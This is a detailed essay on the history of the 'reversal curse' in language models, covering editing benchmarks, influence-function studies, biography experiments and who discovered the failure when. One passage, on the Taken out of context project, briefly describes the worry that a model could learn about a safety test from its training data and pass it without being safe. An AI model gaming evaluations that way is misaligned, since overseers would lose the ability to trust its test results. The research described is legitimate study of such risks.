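*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was the paper that tested reversal directly. It compared many editing methods, including fine-tuning, and introduced a measure called portability, the share of correct answers to questions about the consequences of an edit. One of portability's three parts used reversed questions. If these results had been public in May, they would have been the closest match to the celebrity experiment in the earlier literature.

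The paper was released on 22 May 2023, according to EasyEdit's *An Easy-to-use Knowledge Editing Framework for Large Language Models*, the project page for the same group's software. The May version tested only what the paper calls one-hop consequences. In its example, an edit changes the university that Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, and the model should then answer that he lived in Ann Arbor, not Dublin, as a student. The reversed questions appeared in the second version, dated 11 October 2023, 20 days after *The Reversal Curse*. A preprint keeps its identifier when revised, so a citation can give the May date for results from October.

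Yao and colleagues do not cite the reversal curse paper, and they cite Thibodeau's post for the point that a useful edit must also apply to the fact's implications, so they may have thought of the test independently. They may also have run it before the cutoff, since a conference had accepted their paper by 8 October. But an unpublished experiment could not have helped anyone outside the group.

The test could still have reached the public earlier through EasyEdit, the software in which the group released its code and data. *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the software in August, five weeks before the cutoff. The paper describes portability in general terms and scores it only on questions that combine the edited fact with another fact about the new object. A copy of the project page from March 2024 lists a file of reversed questions, but EasyEdit's dated announcements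 don't give the date the group added it. The file could conceivably have been online before 21 September, but it came without published scores, so a forecaster would have had to find it and run the experiment.

### What the October version found

Yao and colleagues built the reversed questions from ZsRE, an existing collection of questions about facts. They used keywords such as "spouse", "mother" and "brother" to pick out reversible relations, then had GPT-4 write the reversed versions, producing 385 items. One edit changes the father of Nebaioth from Ishmael to Babur, and the reversed question asks who Babur's son is.

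The results for GPT-J appear below, next to each method's success on the edited questions. The success rates come from the larger ZsRE test set, so the two columns do not cover exactly the same facts.

| Method | Edited question | Reversed question |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 54.70% | 8.05% |
| MEND | 98.15% | 0.00% |
| ROME | 99.18% | 46.42% |
| MEMIT | 99.23% | 47.67% |
| In-context editing | 99.96% | 92.96% |

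In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt, along with up to 32 examples of how to use or ignore such facts. ROME scored 48.99% and MEMIT 49.19% on GPT-NeoX, which is more than three times as large as GPT-J, so using a larger model made little difference.

Yao and colleagues concluded that current methods, except in-context editing, "mainly edit one-direction relations". They said these methods change what the model outputs about the subject but leave the object unaffected. The results for fine-tuning and MEND fit this description, but those for ROME and MEMIT do not seem to. If nearly half of the ROME and MEMIT edits really worked in reverse, the claim that edits do not transfer to the reverse direction would be false for these methods, and the results would also contradict the warnings from Meng's team.

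### Why 46% need not mean transfer

ROME succeeds on 99% of the edited questions and on fewer than half of the reversed ones, so its edits do work mainly in one direction. This comparison supports the word "mainly", but the results still conflict with the statement that the object is unaffected.

The scoring method offers a better explanation. In a March 2025 announcement, EasyEdit described its original evaluation method as "token-level teacher-forcing". The evaluator feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and counts how many of those tokens the model would have predicted, so the model does not have to write the answer by itself.

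Suppose the name "Nebaioth" consists of the three tokens "Neb", "ai" and "oth". When asked for Babur's son, a model that has learned nothing in reverse might start to write "Humayun", the name of Babur's real son and successor. If it has to write the whole name, it scores zero. Under teacher forcing, it gets the first token wrong but is then given "Neb", and may correctly predict "ai", then "oth" after "Nebai". It would then score two out of three without having connected Babur with Nebaioth. Many of the questions are about relatives, who often share a surname, so the model can also get tokens right by copying a surname from the question.

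The paper's formula for accuracy does not mention tokens, so it is an inference that Yao and colleagues scored the reversed questions this way. MEND's score of exactly zero counts against the inference, because MEND should have received the same partial credit under that scoring.

In early 2024, EasyEdit's project page gave portability scores on Llama 2 of 10.46 for ROME and 0.14 for MEND. A revised version of the paper by Wang and colleagues gives 57.47 and 56.95 for the same model and dataset. The other accuracy scores for both methods are identical to two decimal places, so evidently the edits were the same and only the measurement of portability had changed. These scores were for one-hop questions, not reversed ones. But if a change in measurement can raise MEND's score from almost nothing to 57 and nearly erase its gap with ROME, the gap between MEND's 0.00% and ROME's 46.42% is not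 safe evidence of a real difference either.

Yao and colleagues found that ROME's edits to GPT-J worked only 37.42% of the time when the question used another name for the subject. Oddly, that is lower than the score for reversed questions, even though an alias refers to the edited subject. Cohen and colleagues tested the same method on the same model and got between 90% and 99% on aliases, depending on the group of facts. Because the benchmarks disagree so much, neither set of scores can be taken as a direct measure of what the edit changed.

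The reversed questions could also have understated transfer by counting some correct answers as errors. Babur had several sons in reality, and the edit adds one without removing the others, so "Humayun" would still be correct but would be marked wrong. Thibodeau's prompt about the famous tower in Rome had the same weakness. The published comparison also has no row for the unedited model, so it is impossible to tell how much of any score the edit produced.

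The fine-tuning result is the most relevant to the reversal curse, but the team trained only one layer of GPT-J, on one fact at a time, and the training succeeded on only about 55% of the edited questions. The 8.05% is what one would expect if little or nothing transferred, but without a baseline we cannot tell which.

On RippleEdits, MEND had the best logical generalization score of the three methods tested with GPT-2 XL, but in the other test, with GPT-J, it got none of the reversed questions right. Although the two tests also used different scoring, this is another reason for caution about treating logical generalization as a measure of reversal.

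### Propagation scores since then

Later benchmarks kept reversal as one part of a larger score. KnowEdit, which the EasyEdit group released in January 2024, reuses facts from RippleEdits and ZsRE. On the recent facts, EasyEdit reported that ROME changed Llama 2's answer to the edited question 85.08% of the time but scored only 37.45% on portability. Stating the edit in the prompt scored 36.93%, so it did not show the advantage that Cohen and colleagues had found. The best method, SERAC, scored 63.52%, but it stores edits in a separate memory and sends matching questions to a second model, so its score is little evidence of what the original model's weights can do.

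In 2025 researchers also tried editing general rules instead of single facts. ROME and MEND still did badly, and even methods that reproduced the new rule often failed to apply it to particular cases.

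## Influence functions and word order, August 2023

Editing a fact is a poor stand-in for pretraining, which is how a language model learns most of what it knows. In August 2023, Grosse, Bae and colleagues published *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, which estimated how much a single training text would change the answers of pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. A text that stated a fact in the same order as the prompt made the answer more probable. When they flipped the order, the estimated effect fell to about what the name alone would have produced.

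No other public evidence before the cutoff came as close to the no-transfer claim. But the team calculated these effects without training any model on the flipped texts, so the result depends on how accurate the calculation is.

### What an influence function estimates

The direct way to measure the effect of one text is to train a model twice, with and without it, and compare the answers. For a large language model this costs far too much. An influence function, a tool that statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimates the difference from a single trained model. It gives the shift in the log-probability of an answer if one training text had slightly more weight:

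influence ≈ qᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ r

- **q**, the query gradient, records for each weight in the model how much a small increase would raise the log-probability of the answer, given the prompt.
- **r**, the training-text gradient, records the same for the log-probability of the training text. It is the direction in which training on that text moves the weights.
- **G**, the curvature matrix, measures how strongly the model's predictions on its training data react to a change in the weights. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks changes that would disturb many predictions and enlarges those that would disturb few. The small constant λ keeps the inverse well defined.

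Suppose a model has only two weights, with q = (2, 1) and r = (1, 1), and G + λI has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The influence is 2 × 1/10 + 1 × 1/1 = 1.2. The first weight matters more for the answer, but it contributes only 0.2 because changing it would disrupt many other predictions.

A score of 1 means that adding one copy of the text would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare in the distributions that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the 52-billion-parameter model.

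G has a row and a column for every weight, so it is too large to store or invert for a model of this size. The team used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of G from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the error signals at its outputs. It then corrects the estimated curvature in each direction. To save computation, the team included only the feed-forward layers and treated the attention weights and word vectors as fixed.

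### From George Washington to Zorald Pfaff

One query paired the prompt "The first President of the United States was" with the answer "George Washington". The team searched the pretraining text for the passages that most influenced that answer. The top passages contained both the name and a phrase like "first President of the United States", and the phrase consistently came first. In the larger models, this held even when the wording varied widely.

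Without a count of how many passages used each order, this pattern is only suggestive. Grosse and colleagues therefore wrote their own training sentences about invented facts and calculated the influence that each would have. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", with the answer "Zorald Pfaff". The other was "Gleem is composed of", with the answer "hydrogenium and oxium". Both gave the same pattern, shown here for Zorald Pfaff:

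| Training sentence | Estimated influence on "Zorald Pfaff" |
|---|---|
| The fact, reworded, with the name after the description | High |
| The same without the name | Near zero |
| The same with a change of meaning | Lower |
| An unrelated sentence | Near zero |
| The fact with the name first | Much lower |
| The name first, with the rest of the fact removed | About the same as the row above |

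Real facts behaved similarly.

The last row is the most important control. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" still had some influence on the answer, but the influence stayed the same when the team deleted the references to the first presidency and Astrobia. The influence therefore came from the name, and the model had gained nothing from what the sentence said about Pfaff.

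This follows almost exactly from the way an autoregressive model reads. Its log-probability for the flipped sentence has two parts:

log p(sentence) = log p(name) + log p(rest | name)

The gradient r and the influence split in the same way. One part comes from learning to produce the name at the start of a text, and the other from learning to produce the description after the name. A text that contains only the name has only the first part. Since deleting the rest of the text made no difference, the second part must be close to zero. The second part measures how much learning to go from A to B helps a model go from B to A, which is what the no-transfer claim is about.

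The first part is above zero, probably because the name has more than one token. The query scores the whole name, and training on any text that contains it makes the model more likely to predict "Pfaff" after "Zorald".

According to the abstract, influence decays to near zero when the order is flipped. This slightly overstates the result for the invented facts, where the name kept some influence, but it is accurate for the relation between the name and the description.

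### English before Mandarin

The team found the same effect in translation. The query was a short English passage about playing frisbee with a dog, followed by its Mandarin translation as the answer. Most of the 100 most influential training texts gave English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations. When the team put the Mandarin first in these texts, their influence fell by at least a factor of ten, and some of the remaining scores may have been noise.

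The one example that the paper prints in full shows a smaller drop. It is a text about a singer's career, in which each sentence appears in both languages:

| Version of the text | Influence | Increase in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| English, then Mandarin | 0.116 | 12% |
| Mandarin, then English | 0.030 | 3% |
| Mandarin only | 0.020 | 2% |

Here, flipping the order cut the influence by a factor of about four, rather than ten. Grosse and colleagues describe the flipped score as similar to the Mandarin-only score, which would mean that almost all of the remaining influence came from training the model to write Mandarin. But the flipped score (0.030) is 50% higher than the Mandarin-only score (0.020), and one example is not enough to tell whether the difference is noise.

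The layout of the text could also explain the extra 0.010. The sentences alternate between the languages, so in the flipped version each English sentence except the last still comes right before a Mandarin one. That Mandarin sentence translates the next English sentence rather than the previous one, but it is about the same singer. The model therefore still gets some practice at writing Mandarin after related English, which a Mandarin-only text does not provide. In that case, the extra 0.010 would come from the remaining English-to-Mandarin order and would not be evidence of transfer.

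The way the texts were selected also exaggerates the drop. The team flipped texts that had ranked among the most influential of the millions they scanned, and almost any change to such a text is likely to lower its score. The sentences about Zorald Pfaff avoid this problem because the team wrote them for the test and showed that rewording them did little to lower their scores. They are better evidence than the translations, though the translations show that the effect is not limited to short statements of fact.

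### Reading in the lower layers, predicting in the upper ones

Grosse and colleagues suggested a mechanism. A transformer processes earlier words from the bottom layer upward, in increasingly abstract form, and works out the exact next word in the top layers. To answer the question about the first president, it therefore has to process the description in its lower layers and produce "George Washington" in its upper layers. A training text that begins with "George Washington" instead trains the lower layers to process the name and the upper layers to produce the description. If the layers do not share weights, changing how the lower layers represent Washington does not directly change what the upper layers can produce.

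The paper's measurements only partly support this hypothesis. For simple facts, such as the composition of water, most of the influence was in the upper layers, where the model would predict the answer if the hypothesis were right. For the translation query, the influence was concentrated in the middle layers, yet word order mattered there too. A clean division between lower layers for reading and upper layers for predicting may therefore not be the whole explanation.

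The influence formula points to a more general reason, which does not need the two kinds of knowledge to sit in different layers. As in the Eiffel Tower calculation, the gradient for a feed-forward matrix is a sum of terms gkᵀ, each an error signal times an input. Take one such term from the training text and another, g′k′ᵀ, from the query. Leaving curvature aside, together they add this amount to the influence:

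(g · g′) × (k · k′)

The product is large only if the inputs are similar *and* the error signals are similar. The curvature correction changes how the formula measures similarity but roughly preserves this product. For the query about Zorald Pfaff, the important terms are:

| What the model practices | Input like the query's? | Target like the query's? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching order: the name after the description | Yes | Yes |
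| Flipped order: the description after the name | No | No |
| Flipped order: a full stop after the description | Partly | No |

Only the first row gives a large product. This agrees with the key-value account of feed-forward layers, and is a reason to think the near-zero result was not specific to the two invented facts.

### What a local estimate can miss

Grosse and colleagues cautioned that their estimates describe how a model reacts to a small change near its final weights. Real training can move the weights far and reorganize what they represent. The team wrote that models might still learn to generalize across word orders through nonlinear processes that influence functions do not capture.

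The reason is that the method calculates the curvature matrix, G, as if the model's outputs changed linearly with the weights. This approximation cannot represent the development of abilities that require several weight matrices to change together, such as the circuit that lets a transformer copy a pattern from earlier in its prompt. Perhaps a model could develop a circuit for reversing facts in the same way, after seeing enough of them in both orders.

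The caveat also affects what the team's accuracy checks can show. Earlier research had found that influence functions match retraining poorly in neural networks, so the team compared EK-FAC with a more modest target, the result of adjusting the model to fit the added text a little better while keeping its outputs and weights close to where they were. On a model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC matched this target about as well as a much slower standard method did. The team did not test how well the target matches real training.

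The method also left out the attention weights and word vectors, so it would have missed any transfer through word vectors used for both input and output, as in GPT-2.

### How directly this foretold the result

The design closely resembles the likelihood test that *The Reversal Curse* reported in September. In both, the training text put an invented name before its description. To separate knowledge of the fact from familiarity with the name, Grosse's team deleted the description, while Berglund's team compared the correct name with another one.

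The August result implies a specific outcome for the September test. If a flipped sentence makes a name more probable only because it contains the name, then fine-tuning on many such sentences should give the correct name no advantage over another name that appeared equally often in the same position, whichever description is in the prompt. In the September test, fine-tuning GPT-3 gave the correct name no detectable advantage.

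Berglund and colleagues wrote that the influence results seemed to predict that a pretrained model would not generalize to both directions of a fact if its training text gave only one, and that their own first experiment confirmed "a closely related prediction." They also noted two weaknesses. The influence results relied on a chain of approximations, although they found the justification for these convincing, and the models were private, so outsiders could not test them.

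The August results still did not settle what would happen in the September experiments. An influence score estimates the effect of one additional copy of a text with slightly more weight, while the September fine-tuning used 30 paraphrases of each fact and repeated them many times. A forecaster could have accepted every number in the August paper and still expected an effect too small to see from one sentence to add up over hundreds of exposures. There is some reason to doubt this, since an effect close to zero stays small when multiplied by a few hundred, but that calculation cannot rule out the nonlinear learning that the team had warned about.

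The evidence for the robustness claim is more mixed. The translation effect appeared at several model sizes, and rewording the invented facts did not remove the advantage of the matching order. The models had also been trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text, in which many facts appear in both orders, yet they apparently had not learned to reverse new ones. This supports robustness in a way that results from the small networks of the 1990s could not. But the method scores one text at a time against a finished model, so it gives little evidence about what happens when someone changes the rest of the training data, as Ma and colleagues later did with their identity bridge.

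The word-order finding was easier to notice than the limits of ROME, because Grosse's team put it in the abstract and the list of main findings. They called it surprising because the same models generalized in sophisticated ways elsewhere. For the largest model, for instance, the texts that most influenced an answer often shared its theme but few of its words. The specialists who found the effect had therefore not taken it for granted in the summer of 2023, but anyone who read their abstract could have expected it from then on.

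### Later tests of influence estimates

Later studies conflict on whether influence functions work on large language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report the most negative results in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two models of about 7 billion parameters on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then used influence scores to find the examples behind a harmful answer. With Llama 2, one influence-function method was 92.5% accurate when half of the examples were harmful, but only 7.3% accurate when 8% were. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts was more than 97% accurate in both cases.

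These failures do not apply directly to the word-order result, because Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC. They also fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, and argued that in this setting multiplying by the inverse curvature matrix hardly differs from making no correction. Grosse's team had already found that leaving out the correction makes the estimates much worse. Li and colleagues also object, correctly, that a change in the weights need not change a model's behavior, but the formula multiplies the change by the query gradient, so it estimates the effect on the answer rather than how far the weights move.

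Studies that removed the high-scoring texts and retrained the model are more encouraging. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random.

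Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ran a larger version of this test on small models with 67 million parameters. For each of 15 points of English grammar, they used EK-FAC to find the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the construction itself, then trained new models without them. In every case, accuracy fell further than after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Accuracy on a given point of grammar fell by a median of 11.4 percentage points when the sentences chosen for it were removed, but by 0.3 when those chosen for another were removed.

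Facts have proved harder to trace than grammar. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied a different influence method to an 8-billion-parameter model in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They checked the method by training the finished model for one step on a high-scoring text and measuring how the probability of the answer changed. The method was better than a keyword search at finding texts that raised this probability, but worse at finding texts that stated the fact. Many influential texts only made a common name or a type of answer more likely.

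*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found this even more clearly in small GPT-2-style models. In models trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact mentioned both of its entities, while 66% mentioned just one. This could be a fault in the method, or it could accurately reflect how these models learn. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 points, so the models evidently got many of their answers from elsewhere.

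If influence methods mostly pick up names, as these results suggest they might, the August paper's finding that only the name mattered in flipped sentences could reflect the method and not the model. The forward sentences are evidence against this. In those, the same calculation for the same invented name gave a lower score when the meaning changed, so the method could detect a relation between Zorald Pfaff and Astrobia. It no longer detected one when the order was flipped.

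A harder problem is that most of these tests check whether texts with high scores matter, while the word-order result depends on a near-zero score being accurate. A method that finds strong effects well can still miss weak ones, or effects that run through parts of the model it leaves out. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.612 for EK-FAC estimates that covered both attention and feed-forward layers, and 0.523 for feed-forward layers alone, where 1 would be perfect. Leaving out attention therefore reduced the correlation only modestly, but an average over many texts cannot show whether attention matters for reversal in particular. In Ma and colleagues' one-layer model, all the weights that learned the facts belonged to attention, and facts learned in the forward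 direction still did not transfer to the reverse direction.

Grosse's team also measured influence only at the end of pretraining, so their scores do not show how a flipped sentence would have affected the model earlier. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Hoogland, 2025) showed that the influence of one text on another can rise, fall and even change sign as a model learns. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that training twice on the same data can produce different models by chance, so a text has a range of possible effects. That paper, which Grosse co-wrote, also gave influence functions a firmer basis by deriving them without the usual assumption that the training problem has a simple bowl shape.

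## How the failure was found, and found again, in 2023

Grosse's team came across the effect of word order while tracing which texts influence a model's answers. Other researchers found it that summer through fine-tuning. According to the contributions statement in *The Reversal Curse*, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland discovered the failure while working on another project, *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023).

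That project was about situational awareness, meaning whether a model knows it is a model and can tell whether people are testing it or using it. The team worried that a model might learn about a safety test from its training data and use that knowledge to pass without being safe. They therefore studied what they called out-of-context reasoning, in which a model has to act on information that was in its training data but is not in its prompt.

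### Chatbots that answer in German

The team invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. Pangolin, for example, answers in German, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 models on descriptions of these chatbots, without any examples of their answers. They then told a model that Pangolin had received a question about the weather, and counted the answer as correct if it was in German.

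Repeating a single description of each chatbot did not work. The best score was 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the team attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description, the largest GPT-3 scored 17%. When the training data also included examples of three other chatbots performing their own tasks, the score rose to 37% for the largest GPT-3 and 10% for the smallest. In a harder version, the prompt used an alias instead of the name, such as "Latent's AI assistant", which the model could connect to Pangolin only through other training documents. The best model scored 9%.

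Word order matters in a project like this because a model has to get from the name to the task to answer as Pangolin. The paraphrases included both "The Pangolin AI replies in German" and "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". The second puts the task before the name, so it is of little use to a model that cannot reverse it. Anyone who varied such descriptions and compared the results had a good chance of noticing the problem.

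Balesni and Cooper Stickland also built the first version of the reversed-instructions experiment that later appeared in *The Reversal Curse*. That experiment is more like the chatbot tests than the invented-celebrities experiment is, so they may have first seen the failure in instructions rather than in facts about people.

### One item in a list of limitations

*Taken out of context* mentions the failure in the fifth of its seven points about limitations and future work. In its invented example, a model trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" does not predict his name when prompted with "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". The team wrote that, in general, training on a = b does not make b = a more probable unless the training data also contains the reversed version. They named this the Curse of Reversal and cited a manuscript in preparation, dated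 August 2023.

The paper came out on 1 September, 20 days before the cutoff, so a reader could have learned of the failure from it. The general statement is almost word for word the no-transfer claim. At least one reader noticed it and wrote online about its connection with the one-way ROME edits. A member of the team replied that a separate paper would be out soon.

The passage gives no scores, model sizes or number of facts, so readers had to take the result on trust. It also does not address the robustness claim. The team suggested shuffling the order of items in the training data, which would remove the symptom, but did not discuss whether examples of *other* facts in both orders would help.

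The failure therefore became public on 1 September. Someone who predicted it after reading that paragraph would have been repeating a reported result, so the paragraph is poor evidence that the failure was predictable.

The team recorded little about their own expectations. The abstract of *Taken out of context* expresses surprise that the models succeeded in acting on the descriptions. The team's only comment on the reversal failure at the time was that they had discovered it during the work. Three weeks later, the abstract of *The Reversal Curse* calls the failure surprising. Neither remark shows what anyone would have predicted before seeing the result.

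### A hundred thousand invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested reversal deliberately in *Physics of Language Models*. They called it inverse search and treated it as one of four basic ways to use stored knowledge, along with retrieving a fact, classifying it and comparing two facts.

The celebrity experiment had added new facts to a model that was already trained, and facts learned during pretraining might have behaved differently. Allen-Zhu and Li addressed this by training small GPT-2-style models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they controlled everything the models had seen. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's date and place of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. The person's name always came first.

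The test gave some of these details and asked for the name. The easiest of its ten kinds of question gave all six details and asked only for a first name. There were 400 first names, so random guessing would have been right about 0.25% of the time. Some harder questions had no unique answer, since 100,000 people shared 67,200 possible birth dates. But Allen-Zhu and Li pointed out that a model with any real ability to search in reverse should still have got some of them right.

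Allen-Zhu and Li also gave the models plenty of practice with reverse questions. They trained them on the questions and answers for half of the people, then tested them on the other half, whose biographies had appeared in training only in the forward direction. They tried both adding the questions after the biographies and mixing the two from the start. They also prepared 16 versions of the biographies, varying the number per person (one, two or five), the wording and the sentence order.

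Accuracy was near zero throughout, even on the easiest question.

These failures are not equally informative, because a model cannot reverse a fact it never properly learned. After training on a single biography per person and then on questions, the models answered only 9.7% of ordinary forward questions correctly, so their failures in reverse are weak evidence. With five differently worded biographies per person and shuffled sentences, they answered more than 96% of forward questions correctly but still almost none in reverse.

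Another version repeated the full name at the start of every sentence, so a birth date in one sentence came before the name in the next. This goes beyond the usual definition of the curse, under which no training document puts B before A. The models still failed, probably because the name had appeared earlier in the biography. They could copy it from there without learning to produce it from the birth date.

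### Moving the name

Accuracy on the questions improved only when the biographies gave some of the details before the name first appeared. Allen-Zhu and Li did this in four further versions, which opened with "The person was born on October 2, 1996" or a similar sentence and held back the name until the second sentence, the third sentence or the end. With no earlier mention of the name to copy, the model had to predict it from those details.

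Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledged that this was no longer inverse search, because the training text gave the facts in the same order as the questions. But the improvement showed that the questions were answerable and the models were large enough to answer them. Without that check, the near-zero scores could have meant that the task was too hard.

The experiment supports the robustness claim more strongly than the celebrity experiment in one respect. The training data included reverse questions as well as forward biographies for half of the people (50,000), while the celebrity data included facts in both orders for only 30 people. Even at this scale, training on reverse questions did not help the models answer them about anyone else.

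The original evidence on model size was weaker because the models were tiny compared with GPT-3. A 2024 revision added models about 5.5 times as large and data on up to 5 million people, with the same result. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that generative models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period", which is too strong. They had varied the wording and order of the biographies but not tried every kind of additional text, and Ma and colleagues later found one kind that produced some reversal.

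### The sentence before

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between June and September 2023. They gave GPT-4 sentences from *Pride and Prejudice* and asked for the sentence before or after. It got the next sentence right 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8%.

In one way, this test suits a deployed model better than the questions about celebrities and their parents, because every copy of the novel has its sentences in the same order. But it measures memory for a long text rather than for a fact about two entities, and people also find it hard to recall the previous line of something they know by heart.

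GPT-4 did much better with the Bible, where it could often find the preceding verse by working in steps. It wrote down the number of the given verse, subtracted one, and recalled the verse with that number. Bible texts online put the number sometimes before the verse and sometimes after it, so the model had seen each step in the direction it needed. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore did not count this as true inverse search.

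### Who published when

On 23 September, Berglund and colleagues announced their paper on a forum. In the discussion, one of them wrote that three concurrent projects had independently discovered the curse "in some form": their own, the influence-function study, and work from David Krueger's group.

The last of these, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023), fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions that gave famous people meaningless aliases. One definition might state that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. The paper tried every possible order of words in the definitions and tested whether the model could then say who "xyz" was. The model did very poorly whenever the alias came after the person's name.

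An earlier paper from the project, *Out-of-context Meta-learning in Large Language Models* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2023), was online by June. But the passage on word order comes from a later version that cites *The Reversal Curse*, so the word-order result may not have been public before September 2023.

The other papers appeared in this order:

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
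| 7 August | Grosse and colleagues publish the influence-function results |
| 1 September | *Taken out of context* appears, with its paragraph on the Curse of Reversal |
| 18 September | Allen-Zhu and Li circulate their paper inside Meta |
| 21 September | *The Reversal Curse* appears |
| 25 September | Allen-Zhu and Li publish their paper |

### Easy to find, but not necessarily expected

Several groups found the same failure within a few months, using influence estimates, fine-tuning and training from scratch. This suggests the failure was easy to find once someone tested for it. The effect is so large that a handful of examples would reveal it. In the forum discussion, the same author called the curse "a basic result once you start exploring this space."

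Counting the discoveries separately overstates how independent they were. *Taken out of context* cites both the influence-function paper and the earlier paper from Krueger's group, and thanks Krasheninnikov, Krueger and Grosse for their comments. This is consistent with the author's statement that the groups found the effect independently, but they knew one another's work and were interested in similar questions, so they were more likely to try similar things.

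Allen-Zhu and Li's paper is the clearest case of a separate discovery. They circulated it at Meta three days before *The Reversal Curse* appeared, and later described the two papers as concurrent. The paragraph about the mayor of Icardsville had been public for 17 days by then, so they could have read it. But they had trained models on 20 versions of the biographies as part of a larger study, so the paragraph probably didn't give them the idea.

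Even fully independent discoveries would not show that anyone expected the failure. Balesni and Cooper Stickland found it by accident, and Grosse's team called their own finding surprising. Allen-Zhu and Li chose to test reversal, so they thought the question worth asking, but they did not report which answer they expected. They attributed the failure to the left-to-right design of autoregressive training only after they had the results.

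Nobody had reported the failure sooner, though GPT-2 had been available since 2019. Judging by the later results of Coda-Forno and colleagues, Kassner's team would probably have found the curse three years earlier if they had run their 2020 experiment on an autoregressive model as well as BERT.

The failure was probably discovered several times in quick succession because what people were studying had changed. By 2023, several groups wanted to know what a model can infer from facts in its training data, and reversing a fact is one of the simplest inferences to try. The timing doesn't settle whether the result should have been a surprise. Before then, researchers may have assumed that reversal would work and seen no reason to check, or some may have thought the failure too obvious to be worth a paper.

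## How much the earlier evidence should have moved a forecaster

By August 2023 a forecaster could have read about word pairs, monkeys, BERT, an edited fact about the Eiffel Tower, and an invented president named Zorald Pfaff. But nobody had yet published the decisive experiment of training an autoregressive model in the ordinary way on facts in one order, then testing it on the same facts in the reverse order. Every earlier case lacked at least one part of this experiment.

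| Case | Date | Autoregressive model? | Ordinary training? | Reversed fact tested? | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple networks (Marcus) | 1998 | No | Yes | Argued, not tested | Weaker recall, no transfer, some robustness |
| People learning word pairs (Kahana) | 2002 | – | – | Yes | None: recall was equal both ways |
| People learning lists (Kahana and Caplan) | 2002 | – | – | Yes | Weaker recall |
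| BERT on artificial facts (Kassner and colleagues) | 2020 | No | Yes | Yes | None: BERT reversed most facts |
| The Eiffel Tower edit (Thibodeau) | 2022 | Yes | No | Yes | Weaker recall |
| Macaques (van Kerkoerle and colleagues) | March 2023 | – | – | Yes | Weaker recall; no transfer, in monkeys |
| RippleEdits (Cohen and colleagues) | July 2023 | Yes | No | Rarely, if at all | Weaker recall, slightly |
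| Influence functions (Grosse and colleagues) | August 2023 | Yes | Pretrained normally, but the effect of flipped texts was an estimate | Yes | Weaker recall, no transfer, some robustness |

The table leaves out the paragraph of 1 September in *Taken out of context*, because it reported the result itself.

Six of the eight cases support the weaker-recall claim. This claim is the easiest to support because any gap between the two directions counts, whatever its cause. For example, the gap in people may come from a habit of favoring one direction, while the gap in ROME arises because it writes a fact only under its subject.

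The no-transfer claim also requires a baseline, because a low score in reverse could still be higher than the score without training. Of the cases that found a gap, only the influence-function and macaque studies included a baseline. Marcus gave an argument but no measurement. BERT's 98% counts directly against the claim, though BERT is a different kind of model.

The earlier evidence includes almost nothing on robustness, understandably, because researchers have to notice a failure before they can try to remove it and show that it persists. Marcus varied the size and training of tiny networks, mostly on copying tasks, and Grosse's team saw the translation effect at several model sizes. Before the cutoff, nobody had published a test of reversal in an autoregressive model trained on *other* facts in both orders.

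### Models could reverse facts in their prompts

A forecaster also had good reasons to expect GPT-3 to succeed. The most obvious was that language models easily reversed facts in their prompts, so it was natural to expect them to reverse facts learned in training too.

Lampinen and colleagues later showed that a model that can reverse facts in its prompt may not be able to reverse facts learned through fine-tuning. Gemini 1.5 Flash reversed facts about celebrities almost perfectly when they were in its prompt but failed after fine-tuning on the same facts, so the difference had to come from how the facts were supplied.

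They then had a model write down what followed from the training sentences, prompting it with examples that included reversals, and added its answers to the training data before fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on this larger set did about as well on reversed questions as one with all the training sentences in its prompt. Language models could evidently work out the reverse of a sentence they were reading, but ordinary fine-tuning did not require this.

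The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller in another experiment. The training data contained 100 comparisons between things with nonsense names, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". The gap may have been smaller because the test sentence supplied both names, so the model never had to recall one. Lampinen and colleagues suggest instead that nonsense words may confuse the model when it reads a long prompt. They tested no other language model.

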